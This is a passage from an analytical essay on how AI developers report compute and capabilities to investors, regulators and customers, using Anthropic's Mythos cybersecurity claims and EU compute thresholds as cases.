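The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, provided a fairer comparison because they had reportedly scanned their code with several AI tools before Mythos arrived. Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. This result isn't conclusive, since curl is a single, very well-checked program that may have had few flaws left to find. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was more impressed and considered Mythos as good as elite security researchers, though Mythos found no new classes of flaw. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was very capable at finding vulnerabilities but that earlier models had been very good too. The practical gain was probably in fewer false alarms and better judgement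 about which flaws mattered.

Anthropic's claim about exploiting flaws was therefore accurate, but its claim of a leap in finding them may have been too strong. That would be a much smaller exaggeration than critics suspected. If older models could already find many of these flaws, people had underestimated those models, perhaps because nobody had spent $100 million trying. A new model's apparent leap can partly reflect how little effort people made to elicit the previous model's abilities.

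Restricting Mythos cost Anthropic sales, which counts against the theory that the claims of danger were just advertising. But the lost sales may have been modest. Anthropic admits in its prospectus that it underestimated its need for compute, and a company short of chips gives up fewer sales by withholding an expensive model.

### Which direction prevails

| What the developer reports | Who rewards a high figure | Who penalises a high figure | What the evidence shows |
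|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing capacity | Investors, large customers, recruits, politicians who want investment | Residents near data centres; US officials, if the developer is Chinese | American developers advertise it and include unbuilt sites; the size of DeepSeek's stock is disputed |
| Compute per model | Few people, mainly investors impressed by scale | Regulators, if the figure is near a threshold | Mostly silence; no proven false low figure |
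| General capability | Customers, investors, recruits | Workers who fear for their jobs; EU officials who classify models | Strong pressure upwards, with some documented exaggeration |
| Dangerous capability | Cybersecurity customers, some investors, governments that want early access | Regulators, courts, and the developer's own safety framework | High claims about hacking; disputed low ratings where safeguards are costly or missing |
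| Having reached AGI | Investors and the press | Until April 2026, Microsoft; people who sue the developer | Upwards, in vague language |

Large computing commitments can also frighten investors. Mills puts Anthropic's at $750 billion, some of which the company must pay even if demand falls short. Investors may also dislike a dangerous model if they expect the government to restrict it. A technology analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) said "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk" after the June directive against Fable 5.

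**Frontier developers** gain little from a low compute count, because their largest models are far above the legal thresholds, and they gain a lot from looking capable. They exaggerate general ability more than they understate it, and mostly don't disclose how much compute each model used. Whether they rate dangerous abilities high or low seems to depend on their safeguards. Leading developers have announced high ratings when they could provide the safeguards, while the most suspicious low rating, for GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy, came where OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate.

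**A smaller developer near 10^25 FLOP** has a reason to understate its compute. Its customers won't notice whether a model took 9.8 or 10.8 × 10^24 FLOP, but the EU's extra duties depend on it. The developer would ideally report low compute and high benchmark scores, and present the combination as efficiency. But if it wants to be known as a frontier developer, a place on the Commission's list has some value. Suppose it is raising €200 million and the listing would make investors pay 5% more for the same stake. The extra €10 million would cover the cost of the duties in the earlier example and remove the incentive to understate. No public case shows which incentive has been stronger.

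**Developers under US export controls** have the most consistent reason to report few chips, because a low number reassures American officials and impresses customers, as with DeepSeek. Their incentives change when they sell access to their models, because customers want to know that they have enough chips to meet demand. The same happens when they go public, because investors want to see their spending, which MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed.

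### Can a company do both at once?

Since different audiences care about different figures, a developer might advertise its total capacity and its models' commercial skills while keeping compute per model and risk ratings low or unstated. Leading companies already do part of this. OpenAI publicises enormous data centres and answered none of the transparency index's questions about compute. But trade secrecy easily explains withholding compute, and keeping risk ratings low or unstated doesn't fit well with what companies have done. OpenAI and Anthropic have both announced that their models reached, or might have reached, serious thresholds in their own frameworks, sometimes when they could easily have waited for more evidence.

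Advertising a large total of compute also limits how far a developer can plausibly understate the compute used for a single model. Suppose a developer advertises a one-gigawatt data centre, enough for about 700,000 H100 chips. At 40% of their peak speed, the chips would perform roughly 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. If the developer then said that its best model had taken less than 10^25 FLOP, that would be at most about half of one percent of the site's capacity over that period. A regulator who had read the advertisement would question that figure, but could not tell from the total whether the model took 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP, and so could catch only very large understatements.

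Commercial and dangerous skills are hard to separate. Mythos raised few false alarms partly because it could write working exploits, which prove that a flaw is real. Customers who wanted reliable bug reports were therefore paying for the same ability that worried governments. A developer could still claim that a model programs very well and hacks poorly, but it would need test results to be believed, and outside testers with access could check them.

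Executives cannot control who hears their boasts. In August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. An investor who believed this would have a reason to buy shares. Sacks called the idea "hubristic" and, according to Fortune (2026), repeated his accusation of regulatory capture. Amodei responded publicly on X, where he rarely posts.

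A prospectus can create the mutual discipline that Farrell and Gibbons described, because investors can sue over it and everyone else, including employees, can read it. Before Anthropic's filing, The State of AI predicted that the company would struggle to play down extreme risks because one of its alignment leads had already described them publicly.

But readers can compare two documents only if both measure the same thing. Anthropic's system card and amended prospectus could give different answers about automated AI research in November because the system card covered a single model and the prospectus covered the whole company. A developer that wanted to impress investors and calm regulators could similarly tell investors how many gigawatts of chips it has and tell regulators only how much compute each model's final training run used, without giving either a false number.
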